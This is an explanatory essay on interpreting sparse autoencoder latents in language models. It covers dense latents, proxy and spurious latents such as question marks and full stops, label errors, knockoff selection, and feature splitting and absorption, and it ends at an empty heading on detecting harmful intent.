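In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found evidence that dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, reconstruct something present in the model's activations and are not just products of SAE training. They took an SAE trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the space spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect.

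The experiment does not show that each dense latent has one meaning. The authors acknowledge that if several signals are present on most tokens, mixtures of them can reconstruct the activations as well as pure directions can. However, they identified a specific function for some dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. At the late layer, 21 dense latents, a fifth of the total, raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another latent affects how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens.

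Other dense latents seem to change meaning from text to text. Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one text, one latent in such a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two fired on healthcare and on a press conference.

Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each latent of this pair in turn and asked a language model which latent's example texts the continuation resembled. The language model answered "unclear" in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair may keep track of whichever idea is currently active, but they could not rule out that it instead represents some general property that is hard to describe. A researcher who only read the texts that activate one of these latents would probably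 call it polysemantic, though it may have a single function.

They explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer concepts. Firing frequency alone cannot distinguish these mixtures from latents with a definite function, so penalizing frequency risks removing both.

### Firing on code

The latent that fires on both Italy and computer code is an illustration. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text is fairly similar, but Bricken and colleagues present it as an example of polysemanticity, not as the best predictor of any concept.

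For each letter, Zhang and colleagues looked for the latent that fires least often while still firing on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. For "b", this latent also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", which are names from computer programs. In the most common outcome across letters and SAEs, the chosen latent fires on 97% of the tokens beginning with the letter, but it fires on 2.7 times as many tokens in total as begin with the letter, which implies a precision of roughly 36%. In 63% of all cases, the chosen latent also has the highest F1 for the letter, so a search for the best predictor would return it.

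The inputs were single tokens from a vocabulary list, however, so the result does not show how the latent behaves on longer passages of code. Zhang and colleagues also do not interpret it as a latent for "b" and code. They conclude that these latents roughly represent "the letter near the start", because across letters the extra tokens are especially likely to have the letter in second place.

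## When firings that look unrelated are not mistakes

A firing is a mistake only relative to the concept assigned to the latent and the labels on the examples, and either can be wrong. If the latent for "b" represents a "b" near the start of a token, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, its firings on "getBean" are correct. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly explain latent 50817 as having a single meaning that doesn't match its name. A latent may also fire correctly on an example that somebody labelled wrongly.

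### Names that are too narrow

Templeton and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet's latents on a small set of code examples, some secure and some with security flaws, to see which latents separated the two kinds. They found one this way and called it "unsafe code". It also fires on prose about security flaws, so anyone who checked that name against ordinary text would find firings where there is no code.

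The latent also fires on images of people bypassing security measures, although Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text. This suggests that it represents security breaches in general, because a latent with just two separate meanings, vulnerable code and talk about vulnerabilities, would have no obvious reason to fire on such images. Another latent fires on discussions of backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) and on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside.

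When the researchers set the "unsafe code" latent to five times its highest observed activation, the model wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw. The latent therefore influences the code the model writes, but this doesn't show what its firings on prose do. The examples are also selected, and Templeton and colleagues call the evidence that latents cover both concrete and abstract cases very preliminary.

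A similar case comes from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of text. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes SAEs that the company trained on the model's layer 26 while working with its developers at the Arc Institute. One latent, f/19746, fires mainly on prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Evo 2's developers report that it also fires on spacers, the short pieces of DNA that a bacterium keeps from viruses it has encountered and uses to recognize them later. Spacers are stored in a part of the genome called a CRISPR array. A database of prophages doesn't list spacers, so these firings would count as errors, but they are correct if the latent represents DNA from viruses that infect bacteria.

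The latent might instead have learned the layout of a CRISPR array. One way to tell is to scramble the letters of the spacers and leave the rest of the array alone. The latent should then stop firing if it detects viral DNA and keep firing if it detects the layout.

The broader meaning doesn't explain everything the latent does. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, tested f/19746 on all the genomes in its test set. The latent fired cleanly on prophages in some genomes, but in others it gave a noisy signal throughout or fired outside prophages. Some of the firings outside prophages might be on spacers, or on prophages missing from the labels, but that wouldn't easily explain a noisy signal throughout a genome. The latent's predictions had an average correlation of 0.636 with the labels, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier that also used Evo 2.

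Sometimes the right concept groups cases differently from the observer's, rather than just covering more of them. Templeton and colleagues recall a dispute about Othello-GPT, a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions meaning "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here", but the model represents whether the piece belongs to the player whose turn it is.

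Suppose a unit fires exactly when the current player has a piece on a certain square. It fires on black pieces when black is to move and on white pieces when white is to move. If each player is to move half the time, regardless of which colour is on the square, the unit fires on half of the black pieces and half of the white ones. Its AUC for telling black from white is then 0.5, the same as guessing, even though it perfectly represents whether the current player has a piece there.

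### The neuron for cats and cars

A neuron in an image-recognition network shows how researchers can check for a hidden common meaning. *Feature Visualization*, an article from 2017, describes how to generate images that activate a neuron strongly. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. By itself this tends to produce one kind of image, so *Feature Visualization* (2017) generates several at once and adds a term that rewards differences between them:

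$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a) \cdot \operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_a) \rVert \, \lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_b) \rVert}$$

For each image $a$, the table $G_a$ records how strongly each pair of units in a layer fires at the same places in the image, and $\operatorname{vec}$ flattens the table into a list. The fraction measures how similar two images are by this standard, so $C$ rises as the images become less alike.

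For one neuron, the method generated images of cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that the neuron responds to cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, and conclude that these have no subtle feature in common. The website AISafety.info illustrates the reasoning with the example of sleekness. If the neuron represented sleekness, the images should also have included other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, but they did not.

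This is good evidence against sleekness, though not conclusive. The method looks for images that activate the neuron very strongly, so it could miss ferrets if they activate it only moderately. The pressure for variety can also add things that have nothing to do with the neuron, such as stray eyes. Measuring the neuron's response to photographs of ferrets would be a more direct test. The result counts only against sleekness and similar themes, so testing a different theme would require working out what else should activate the neuron and checking whether it does.

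The same method can also reveal a common meaning. For another neuron in the network, a single generated image showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated more varied images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they changed their interpretation to fur texture. They then found that one of the real photographs that activated the neuron showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Responding to the spoon is an understandable error for a neuron that detects fur texture, but the dog-head interpretation would leave it unexplained.

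Olah and colleagues also describe a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons seem to help detect the edges of objects, especially when the background is blurred. Few people would have thought of this concept before seeing the neurons, so a search based on a list of familiar concepts would probably have missed it.

### Labels that are wrong

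The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) is a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent 369585, from an SAE with about a million latents trained on Gemma 2 9B, predicts which sentences are labelled ungrammatical with an AUC of 0.76. They read sentences that the latent fired on but CoLA labels as grammatical, and most were ungrammatical.

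Reading only a latent's apparent errors is a weak test of the labels, because a strict reader can find fault with many labels. If the reader rejects the labels on 60 of 100 such sentences, but also on 55 of 100 sentences that have the same label and don't activate the latent, then the latent's firing is little evidence that a label is wrong. The reader needs to judge both groups without knowing which is which.

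Kantamneni and colleagues ran a fairer test by drawing 1,000 CoLA sentences at random and asking three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) whether each was acceptable. The majority vote differed from the label for 25% of the sentences.

Errors on this scale would limit the score of even a perfect latent. Suppose that half of the sentences are ungrammatical and that a random quarter of the labels are wrong. A latent that fires on every ungrammatical sentence and on nothing else would then fire on 75% of the sentences labelled ungrammatical and 25% of those labelled grammatical. By the formula for a latent that is either on or off, its AUC would be

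$$\frac{1 + 0.75 - 0.25}{2} = 0.75$$

An AUC of 0.76 on such labels therefore doesn't show that a latent is imprecise.

Latent 369585 also makes errors of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues trained three classifiers on the original CoLA labels: a logistic regression on the whole activation vector, a probe using 128 latents, and a classifier using latent 369585 alone. They then scored the classifiers against the language models' vote on sentences not used in training. All three were about as accurate as the original labels, which agree with the vote about 75% of the time. If the vote was right, a perfect latent would have scored close to 100%.

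On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single latent did best, followed by the 128-latent probe, with logistic regression considerably further behind. But these disputed sentences make up a quarter of the total, so a classifier that is right on a share $x$ of them can be right on only $1 - x/3$ of the others if its overall accuracy is 75%. The three had roughly equal overall accuracy, so the latent's lead on the disputed sentences implies that it did worse on the rest.

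A likely reason for the latent's lead is that logistic regression has thousands of weights and so can fit some of the labelling errors, while a classifier with one latent has little more than a cut-off to set. The latent was less affected by bad labels, but it was not a better detector of ungrammatical sentences overall. It was also not needed to find the bad labels, since most of the sentences that logistic regression marked as ungrammatical, against their labels, were truly ungrammatical too.

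The vote may be wrong in many cases. In a similar check for CoLA, native English speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels. If that is the labels' true error rate, at least 12 of the 25 percentage points come from mistakes by the language models. The latent is also part of a language model, so it may sometimes match the vote because language models treat the same sentences as unusual, whether or not they are ungrammatical.

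### A theme for any mixture

A researcher can explain away almost any stray firing by renaming the latent or correcting its labels. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent for transport infrastructure that fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. It also fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts, and they give this as an example of weak firings that still bear some relation to a latent's main meaning. A reader might rename the latent "ways through something", which fits the tunnels, the wormholes and the holes. That may be what it means, but the reader would have chosen the name to fit firings they already knew about.

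A reader can easily find a theme that fits unrelated firings by chance. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reader can think of 1,000 themes, each of which independently covers a random half of all kinds of text. If a latent fires on four unrelated kinds, each theme has a 1 in 16 chance of covering all four, so about 60 themes will fit. Even if it fires on ten, there is a 62% chance that at least one theme covers them all.

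New firings are much harder to fit by luck. If the reader picks one theme and then finds ten more kinds of text that activate the latent, a theme that fitted only by chance has a 1 in 1,024 probability of covering all of them. **A proposed theme should therefore count as the latent's meaning only if it predicts new firings before anyone has seen them.**

The new inputs must also distinguish the theme from a list of separate meanings. More cats and cars cannot show whether a neuron represents sleekness, because it would fire on them either way, but ferrets can, because they are sleek and are neither cats nor cars. The theme must also predict which inputs the latent will not fire on, since a theme as broad as "things people write about" would otherwise pass every test. "Ways through something" predicts that the transport latent will fire on the eye of a needle and not on railway signals, while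 "transport infrastructure" predicts the reverse. When Olah and colleagues tested neurons that seemed to detect curves, they drew curves at many angles, along with straight lines and sharp corners. Each neuron fired only on curves near its expected angle and did not fire strongly on the lines or corners.

Templeton and colleagues followed much the same procedure with another latent, which fired on a Python program where someone had misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". They tried several explanations in turn, each time choosing an input that could prove the explanation wrong:

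| Proposed meaning | New input | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in Python | The same misspelling in the languages C and Scheme | silent | fires |
| Typos of any kind | The same misspelling in English directions | fires | silent |
| Typos in code | Division by zero, and a request to repeat a message −1 times | silent | fires |

The results count against all three explanations and support a broader one, that the latent represents errors in code. The texts that activate it most include attempts to add a string to a number and claims that 1 equals 2. Templeton and colleagues don't claim the latent covers every kind of error, and they suspect other latents represent other kinds.

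Alternatively, the latent may only predict an error message. Most of the errors would produce one, and when the researchers set the latent to a high value on a correct program, the model output one anyway. The request to repeat a message −1 times is evidence against this, because Python prints nothing in that case. But the model may have wrongly predicted an error message there, so a better test would be a program that runs normally but gives the wrong answer.

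## Latents that track something which accompanies the concept

If the latent for errors in code only predicts error messages, it has one clear meaning but is mislabeled. The same can be true of any proxy latent. For example, a latent that fires on every question mark and nothing else is perfectly monosemantic. In a contrast set where only the harmless prompts contain questions, it also predicts harmlessness, but it would be a mistake to interpret it as a harmlessness latent.

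Improving the SAE does not correct this mistake. A wider dictionary or a better L0 may separate the meanings of a polysemantic latent, but a question-mark latent already has only one meaning, and a purer version of it might predict the label even better. Renaming also helps less than it did with "unsafe code", where the broader name still covered what the researchers were looking for. Renaming this latent "question marks" leaves them without a latent for harmlessness.

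A search for the latent that best predicts a concept can pick a proxy even if the SAE has a latent for the concept itself. Suppose a latent for harmlessness fires on 60% of harmless prompts and 5% of harmful ones, while a latent for question marks fires on 80% and 10%. If both latents are either on or off, the harmlessness latent has an AUC of 0.775 and the question-mark latent has 0.85. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE may represent a misleading correlate just as well as the real signal, so a probe restricted to a few latents will not necessarily use the right ones.

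### Numbers, full stops and length

The largest set of examples comes from the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. For each task, they trained a one-latent probe on each of the 128 top-ranked latents and had GPT-4o describe the best one. They list several of the winners as potentially spurious:

| Task | Description of the best latent | AUC on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines from the Obama administration | strings of numbers | 0.782 |
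| The similar task for Trump | dates and percentages in political or historical contexts | 0.812 |
| Text by people or by ChatGPT | statistical or numerical data | 0.816 |
| Questions about causes | questions, especially with "Why?" | 0.947 |
| Three tasks on categories of news | mathematical or programming notation | 0.988 to 0.991 |

The ChatGPT case is the best documented. Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead authors, had described it in an earlier post, where they used an SAE with a million latents. They noticed that SAE probes did unusually well on this task with little training data, and that a single latent reached an AUC of about 0.80. That latent detected whether the last token was a full stop. They then counted the last tokens and found that the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop much more often than the human texts, which more often ended in a space.

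The ending mattered so much because the probes used only the activations at the last token. If the latent were either on or off, an AUC of 0.816 would mean that the share of texts it fired on was 63 percentage points higher for ChatGPT texts than for human ones. The paper's own latent, from a different SAE with about 131,000 latents, also fired mainly on punctuation. Changing the SAE did not remove the problem because it came from the texts.

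GPT-4o's description of this latent, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", was wrong. That weakens the Obama case, which rests on a very similar description. The latent in that case may track numbers that happen to be more common in headlines from those years, or it may track something else about the headlines, such as punctuation. Counting the numbers in the two groups of headlines would help settle this, as counting the last tokens did for ChatGPT.

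The description of the latent in the news tasks also seems to be wrong, since Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it tracks the length of the text. The same latent was the best predictor in all three tasks, which could not have happened if each task had compared one category with all the others in a single pool of stories. A latent's activation can rank one category at the top and another at the bottom, but a third would have to lie between them and could not reach 0.99. The difference in length therefore probably arose when somebody assembled the examples for each task.

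This latent also performed best on a fourth task, with an AUC of 1.000. The task's name suggests that the goal was to identify short texts. Kantamneni and colleagues list this result as spurious too, but if length was the concept, the latent correctly detected it in that task and was a proxy only in the other three.

It can be hard to distinguish a concept from what accompanies it. English speakers usually ask about causes with "why", so a latent for "Why?" is a better substitute for the concept of asking about a cause than a full stop is for machine authorship. It would still miss "What made her leave?" Candidate latents for reasoning raise a similar difficulty, because certain words are common wherever people reason.

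### Questions and academic formatting

Smith and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat model. They took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a collection of requests for testing whether models refuse, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions.

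Such a latent can score well without covering most of the harmless prompts. If half of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones were questions, a latent that fired only on questions, and on all of them, would have an AUC of 0.75 when firing counts as evidence of harmlessness rather than harm. The researchers found other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets. They made the formatting of the two collections more alike before their main experiments, but this removes only the differences that somebody has noticed.

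*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), describes a similar problem. They used synthetic prompts to train classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, one using SAE latents and another using raw activation vectors. A latent that fires on instructions for formatting academic publications was often among those that counted most heavily towards "harmless". It was active in 10–15% of the examples in three synthetic datasets, and a strong majority of those examples were harmless.

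The researchers say that a model might sensibly associate academic formatting with innocent purposes. The correlation held in their data and was misleading only for building a classifier that works on other data. Adding such formatting to harmful prompts caused errors in both the classifier that used latents and the one that used raw activations.

They also set the latent to zero and retrained the classifier without it. Performance fell on several synthetic test sets but stayed about the same on the set they call "human". Someone who judged the change by the affected synthetic sets would have put the latent back. Those sets were separate from the training data but probably had the same correlation between formatting and harmlessness.

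### What luck alone can achieve

Smith and colleagues distinguish noise, which fits only the training examples, from spurious correlations, which also hold in new examples from the same source but not elsewhere.

The earlier estimate of what luck can achieve among 32,000 latents extends to an SAE with 131,072. Suppose again that their activations are independent of each other and of the label. In a sample with $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative examples, the AUC of any one latent then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

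$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

With 50 examples of each kind, this is about 0.058. The AUC is roughly normally distributed, so the probability that every latent stays below $0.5 + z\sigma$ is $\Phi(z)^{131072}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. That probability is one half when $z$ is about 4.4, so the best latent will typically reach about

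$$0.5 + 4.4\,\sigma$$

| Balanced examples | Standard deviation of one latent's AUC | Typical AUC of the best latent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.058 | about 0.75 |
| 1,024 | 0.018 | about 0.58 |

With only 20 examples, ten of each kind, a latent can get a perfect score by luck. A random ranking puts all ten positives above all ten negatives with probability 1 in 184,756. Among 131,072 latents that rank at random, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about one half.

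These figures are approximate and probably too high for real SAEs, because most latents are inactive on most tokens. In the SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues used for their descriptions, the average L0 is 114. The last tokens of 100 examples would therefore produce about 11,400 firings, so at least nine in ten latents would never fire and would score exactly 0.5. A latent that fired on three examples, all positive, would reach only 0.53. To reach 0.75, a latent that is either on or off has to fire on 25 more positives than negatives. Real latents are also correlated, so the search has fewer independent chances of a lucky result.

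Most of the proxy latents in the table score too high to be explained by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues trained on up to 1,024 examples and measured the AUCs on separate test sets, which had at least 100 examples and 1,945 on average. Even if they had picked the best of 128 latents by its score on a balanced test set of 100 examples, chance alone would typically have produced an AUC of about 0.65. Only one of the latents they call potentially spurious scores lower. It scores 0.638 on questions about people's beliefs, and its description concerns status or condition in technical and medical contexts.

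Test data guard against lucky results only if researchers don't also use them to choose the best method. Subhash and Josh write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets because the two researchers had taken the best of several test AUCs. When they used separate validation data to choose the method, they could no longer reliably pick the better one.

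A real correlation, by contrast, does not disappear with more data. The full-stop latent would keep scoring about 0.82 on new texts from the same source, so collecting more of them would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong latent.

### Knockoffs

Researchers often want to select many latents at once and know how many were selected by chance. Enkhbayar adapts a statistical method for this, Model-X knockoffs, which aims to limit the false discovery rate (the average share of selected latents that have no real association with the label).

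The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each latent's activations. The copies reproduce the correlations among the latents, but the method generates them without using the labels. It then trains a logistic regression on the originals and copies together, and compares the weight $\beta_j$ of each original with the weight $\tilde\beta_j$ of its copy:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

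If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its copy, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents at or below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones are at or above $t$. The method uses the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and selects every latent with $W_j \ge t$. Here $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher is willing to accept.

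Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative, using Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. With $q$ set to 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of 512 latents passed it. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or less.

The 10% limit holds on average over many repetitions, so more than a tenth of these 129 could be false. It also depends on knowing how the activations are distributed. Enkhbayar approximates them with a Gaussian, which poorly fits activations that are never negative and often exactly zero. The method tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, which left out the rarely active ones.

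A latent may fail because the sample is too small or because other latents already supply the same information, so Enkhbayar can't conclude that the 75% of candidates that failed carry no relevant signal. Useless latents also produce negative values of $W_j$ by chance, and the method relies on this to set its threshold. The most negative values therefore don't by themselves support Enkhbayar's suggestion that those latents represent misleading patterns.

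Knockoffs cannot reveal that a label is confounded, meaning that something else in the data varies with it. In a comparison of Alpaca with HarmBench, for example, question marks predict the label. The knockoff copy of the question-mark latent is related to the label only through what it shares with other latents, so the original would tend to outperform it, and the method would be right to select the original. The method tests whether a latent adds information about the label, not whether the label isolates the intended concept.

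The one exception is when the candidates include a latent that fully captures harmlessness. Question marks would then add nothing to the prediction, and the method would treat the question-mark latent as useless. But if the harmlessness latent made errors that question marks could help correct, the question-mark latent would still count as a true discovery. Enkhbayar expects the selected latents to hold up on new data from the same distribution, but a proxy latent does too.

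### Using latents to debug datasets

A proxy latent can help researchers find faults in their data once they know what it tracks. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the missing questions with only dense probes, unless they had read through the prompts. The SAE need not come from the model researchers plan to monitor, since the fault is in the data.

Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that an ordinary probe on raw activations could reveal the same fault in the ChatGPT dataset. They trained a logistic regression to separate the two kinds of text, ran it on about 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. Most were punctuation, including several that combined full stops with quotation marks or brackets. But the top token was a start-of-text marker and the third was the letter Q, so a reader still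 had to spot the pattern.

Subhash and Josh first believed that only SAEs could find such faults, but their supervisor, Neel Nanda, suggested trying the probe as a check. They still found the work much easier with latents, because websites already display the texts that activate each one. They also expect the probe to miss some correlates, because it combines everything that predicts the label into one direction. Its top tokens may show only the strongest correlate, whereas a ranking of latents can list weaker ones separately.

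Researchers can also look for correlates without using a model's activations. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them but are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as an expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text. Patterns like "ends in a full stop", "contains a question mark" and "has fewer than 50 words" are easy to express this way, but a general idea like academic formatting is harder. Evaluating an expression on every example gives an exact count of matches, so researchers don't have to rely on an automatic description of a latent.

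Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use latents to find correlations when there is no label at all. They run each text through a language model with an SAE and record which of its 65,536 latents fire. For each pair of latents they compute the normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p_{ij}}{p_i\, p_j}}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

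Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of texts on which each latent fires, and $p_{ij}$ is the share on which both fire. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always fire together. Suppose that 3 texts in 1,000 are in Croatian, 5 in 1,000 contain many emojis, and all the Croatian texts contain many emojis. The score is about 0.91, although the pattern involves very few texts. The researchers keep only pairs with high scores and dissimilar descriptions, to avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

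They tested the method by adding ten generated texts to 990 ordinary ones. The generated texts contained artificial correlations, including one between Croatian and emojis. The latents recovered the correlations. A language model that read the texts and listed correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

Chance matches are a bigger problem here, because 65,536 latents form about 2.1 billion pairs. Two latents that each fire on only one text get a perfect score if it happens to be the same text. To check pairs from real data, the researchers had a language model judge independently whether each property was present. The correlations it confirmed were generally stronger than those for pairs that other methods proposed.

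They then applied the method to 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, a chat model. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts tended to occur with latents for hope in the responses. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which appeared in answers to mathematics problems because it was in the formatting instructions for the model that generated the data. Tests on new prompts showed that Tulu-3 had learned to write the sentence in response to problems with several parts and a named or described character, and sometimes in response to programming problems. A related model without this training never wrote it.

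Sam Marks, a co-author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, is not sure that latents have an advantage in discovering correlates. He thinks they are more distinctive for removing a known correlate when researchers have no labelled data that isolate it. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. Researchers can remove the latents that seem to be about gender without collecting biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. Another participant in the discussion doubts that this situation would often arise, since people could put the same effort into collecting such data instead. Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words works well on this task, which makes the latents' success less impressive.

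Removing latents in this way requires recognizing which ones to remove, and automatic descriptions are an unreliable guide. Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to detecting "living room". It ranked a latent for scientific experiments and laboratory equipment last, but on the French translations of the prompts, that latent had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.64 for the living room latent.

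## Concepts that no single latent covers

The living room latent has one meaning and is correct where it fires, but it detects an English phrase rather than a kind of room, so it captures only part of the concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues came across this latent, number 122774, while trying to explain why SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. The SAE probes might have relied on correlates, or on latents that track the concept only in the kind of text used for training. To check for correlates, the researchers cut an eight-latent probe for "living room" down to the single latent with the most relevant description. That raised its AUC on the French prompts by only 0.024, far less than the drop they wanted to explain. The AUC of latent 122774 alone fell from 0.99 to 0.64. The latent also fired more strongly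 on the English phrase "living room" than on any of GPT-4o's translations of it into 15 languages.

The latent does not fire on the French phrase, but its AUC on the French prompts was above 0.5, so it must have fired on something else in some of them. The researchers do not explain why.

A probe could cover both languages by adding a latent for the French phrase, if the SAE has one. But that latent would probably be inactive on English prompts, so training only on English wouldn't lead the probe to use it. A sparse probe whose latents each cover only part of a concept can therefore fit its training data and still fail on new data.

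### Splitting and absorption

SAEs break concepts into fragments in two main ways. One is splitting, in which a concept that has a single latent in a narrow SAE has several in a wider one, each for a part of the concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

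*A is for Absorption* describes an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, in which one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". A search for the best single latent for the letter would return one of them and miss the tokens the other covers. In a typical case of splitting, adding a second latent to a probe raises its F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent adds less than 0.01, so a few latents are enough to recover the concept.

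Absorption, in which specific latents fire in place of a general one, is harder to repair. The general latent still fires on most cases of the concept, so researchers who read only the texts that activate it can easily miss the scattered exceptions.

The sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Suppose a model stores "starts with S" in the direction $s$ and the word "short" in the direction $h$, at right angles to each other and each of length 1. The activation vector for "short" is then $s + h$. An SAE with one clean latent for each direction has to fire both. It can save activity by adding some of $s$ to the decoder direction of the "short" latent and firing the "starts with S" latent less. If $\delta$ is the share of $s$ that the "short" latent takes over, the reconstruction is

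$$(1-\delta)\,s + (h + \delta s) = s + h$$

This is exact for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, but the penalty is not the same:

| On the token "short" | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the "starts with S" latent | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Activation of the "short" latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Sum weighted by the length of each decoder direction | 2 | 1.62 | 1.41 |

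On other words that start with S, the general latent fires at strength 1 whatever $\delta$ is, so full absorption gives the lowest penalty overall. *A is for Absorption* uses the plain sum of activations in its proof. Templeton and colleagues weight each activation by the length of its decoder direction. Absorption still lowers this weighted penalty, but by less, because the "short" latent's direction grows longer as it takes on $s$.

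SAEs that fix the number of active latents also favour absorption, since it frees a place for another latent. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a simplified case with two latents, that both kinds of SAE favour splitting and absorption over the clean solution when reconstruction is equally good. It proposes an extra training term that compares how latents are used across the examples in a batch, to encourage each latent to stand for a whole concept.

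The argument assumes that "short" never occurs without "starts with S", which is true of spelling but not of most pairs of concepts. *A is for Absorption* also tests a looser case on artificial data, where a specific direction occurred with a general one 95% of the time. The general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both directions were present. A researcher who set the cut-off at 0.7 would count those weakened firings as misses.

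### The missing S words

First letters make a good test of absorption because the labels are indisputable. *A is for Absorption* used Gemma 2 2B and a large set of public SAEs, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The prompts showed a few words with their first letters, and the model had to give the first letter of another word. For each letter, the researchers compared the best latent with a logistic regression trained on the whole activation vector at that word.

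No SAE matched the logistic regression. At low L0, the best latents tended to have high precision and low recall. At high L0, they tended to have low precision and high recall, as they became polysemantic. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best L0 differed between letters.

In one SAE from layer 3, latent 6510 had an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the logistic regression classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, a latent for variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the logistic regression's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 usually does on S words, so it contributed about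 as much of the S direction as latent 6510 usually does.

To test whether this contribution mattered, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the direction for S before setting it to zero. The model was therefore using a latent that appears to be about only one word to identify S as the first letter of "short".

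Other word latents may similarly combine several concepts. *A is for Absorption* cites an experiment by Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, who trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

The researchers counted a case as absorption only if all the main latents for the letter failed to fire, the logistic regression was correct, and one other latent, partly aligned with the letter's direction, had an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next. This probably undercounts absorption, because it excludes cases where the main latent fires weakly or absorption is spread across several latents. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0. So although a larger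 dictionary might separate the meanings of a polysemantic latent, it can also make a general latent fail to fire in more of the cases it should cover.

Adding a few latents to a probe does not fill these gaps, because each absorbing latent typically covers only variants of one word. Researchers would need to find all the absorbing latents, and a description like "the word 'short'" does not suggest that a latent belongs in a detector for the letter S.

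### Detecting harmful intent

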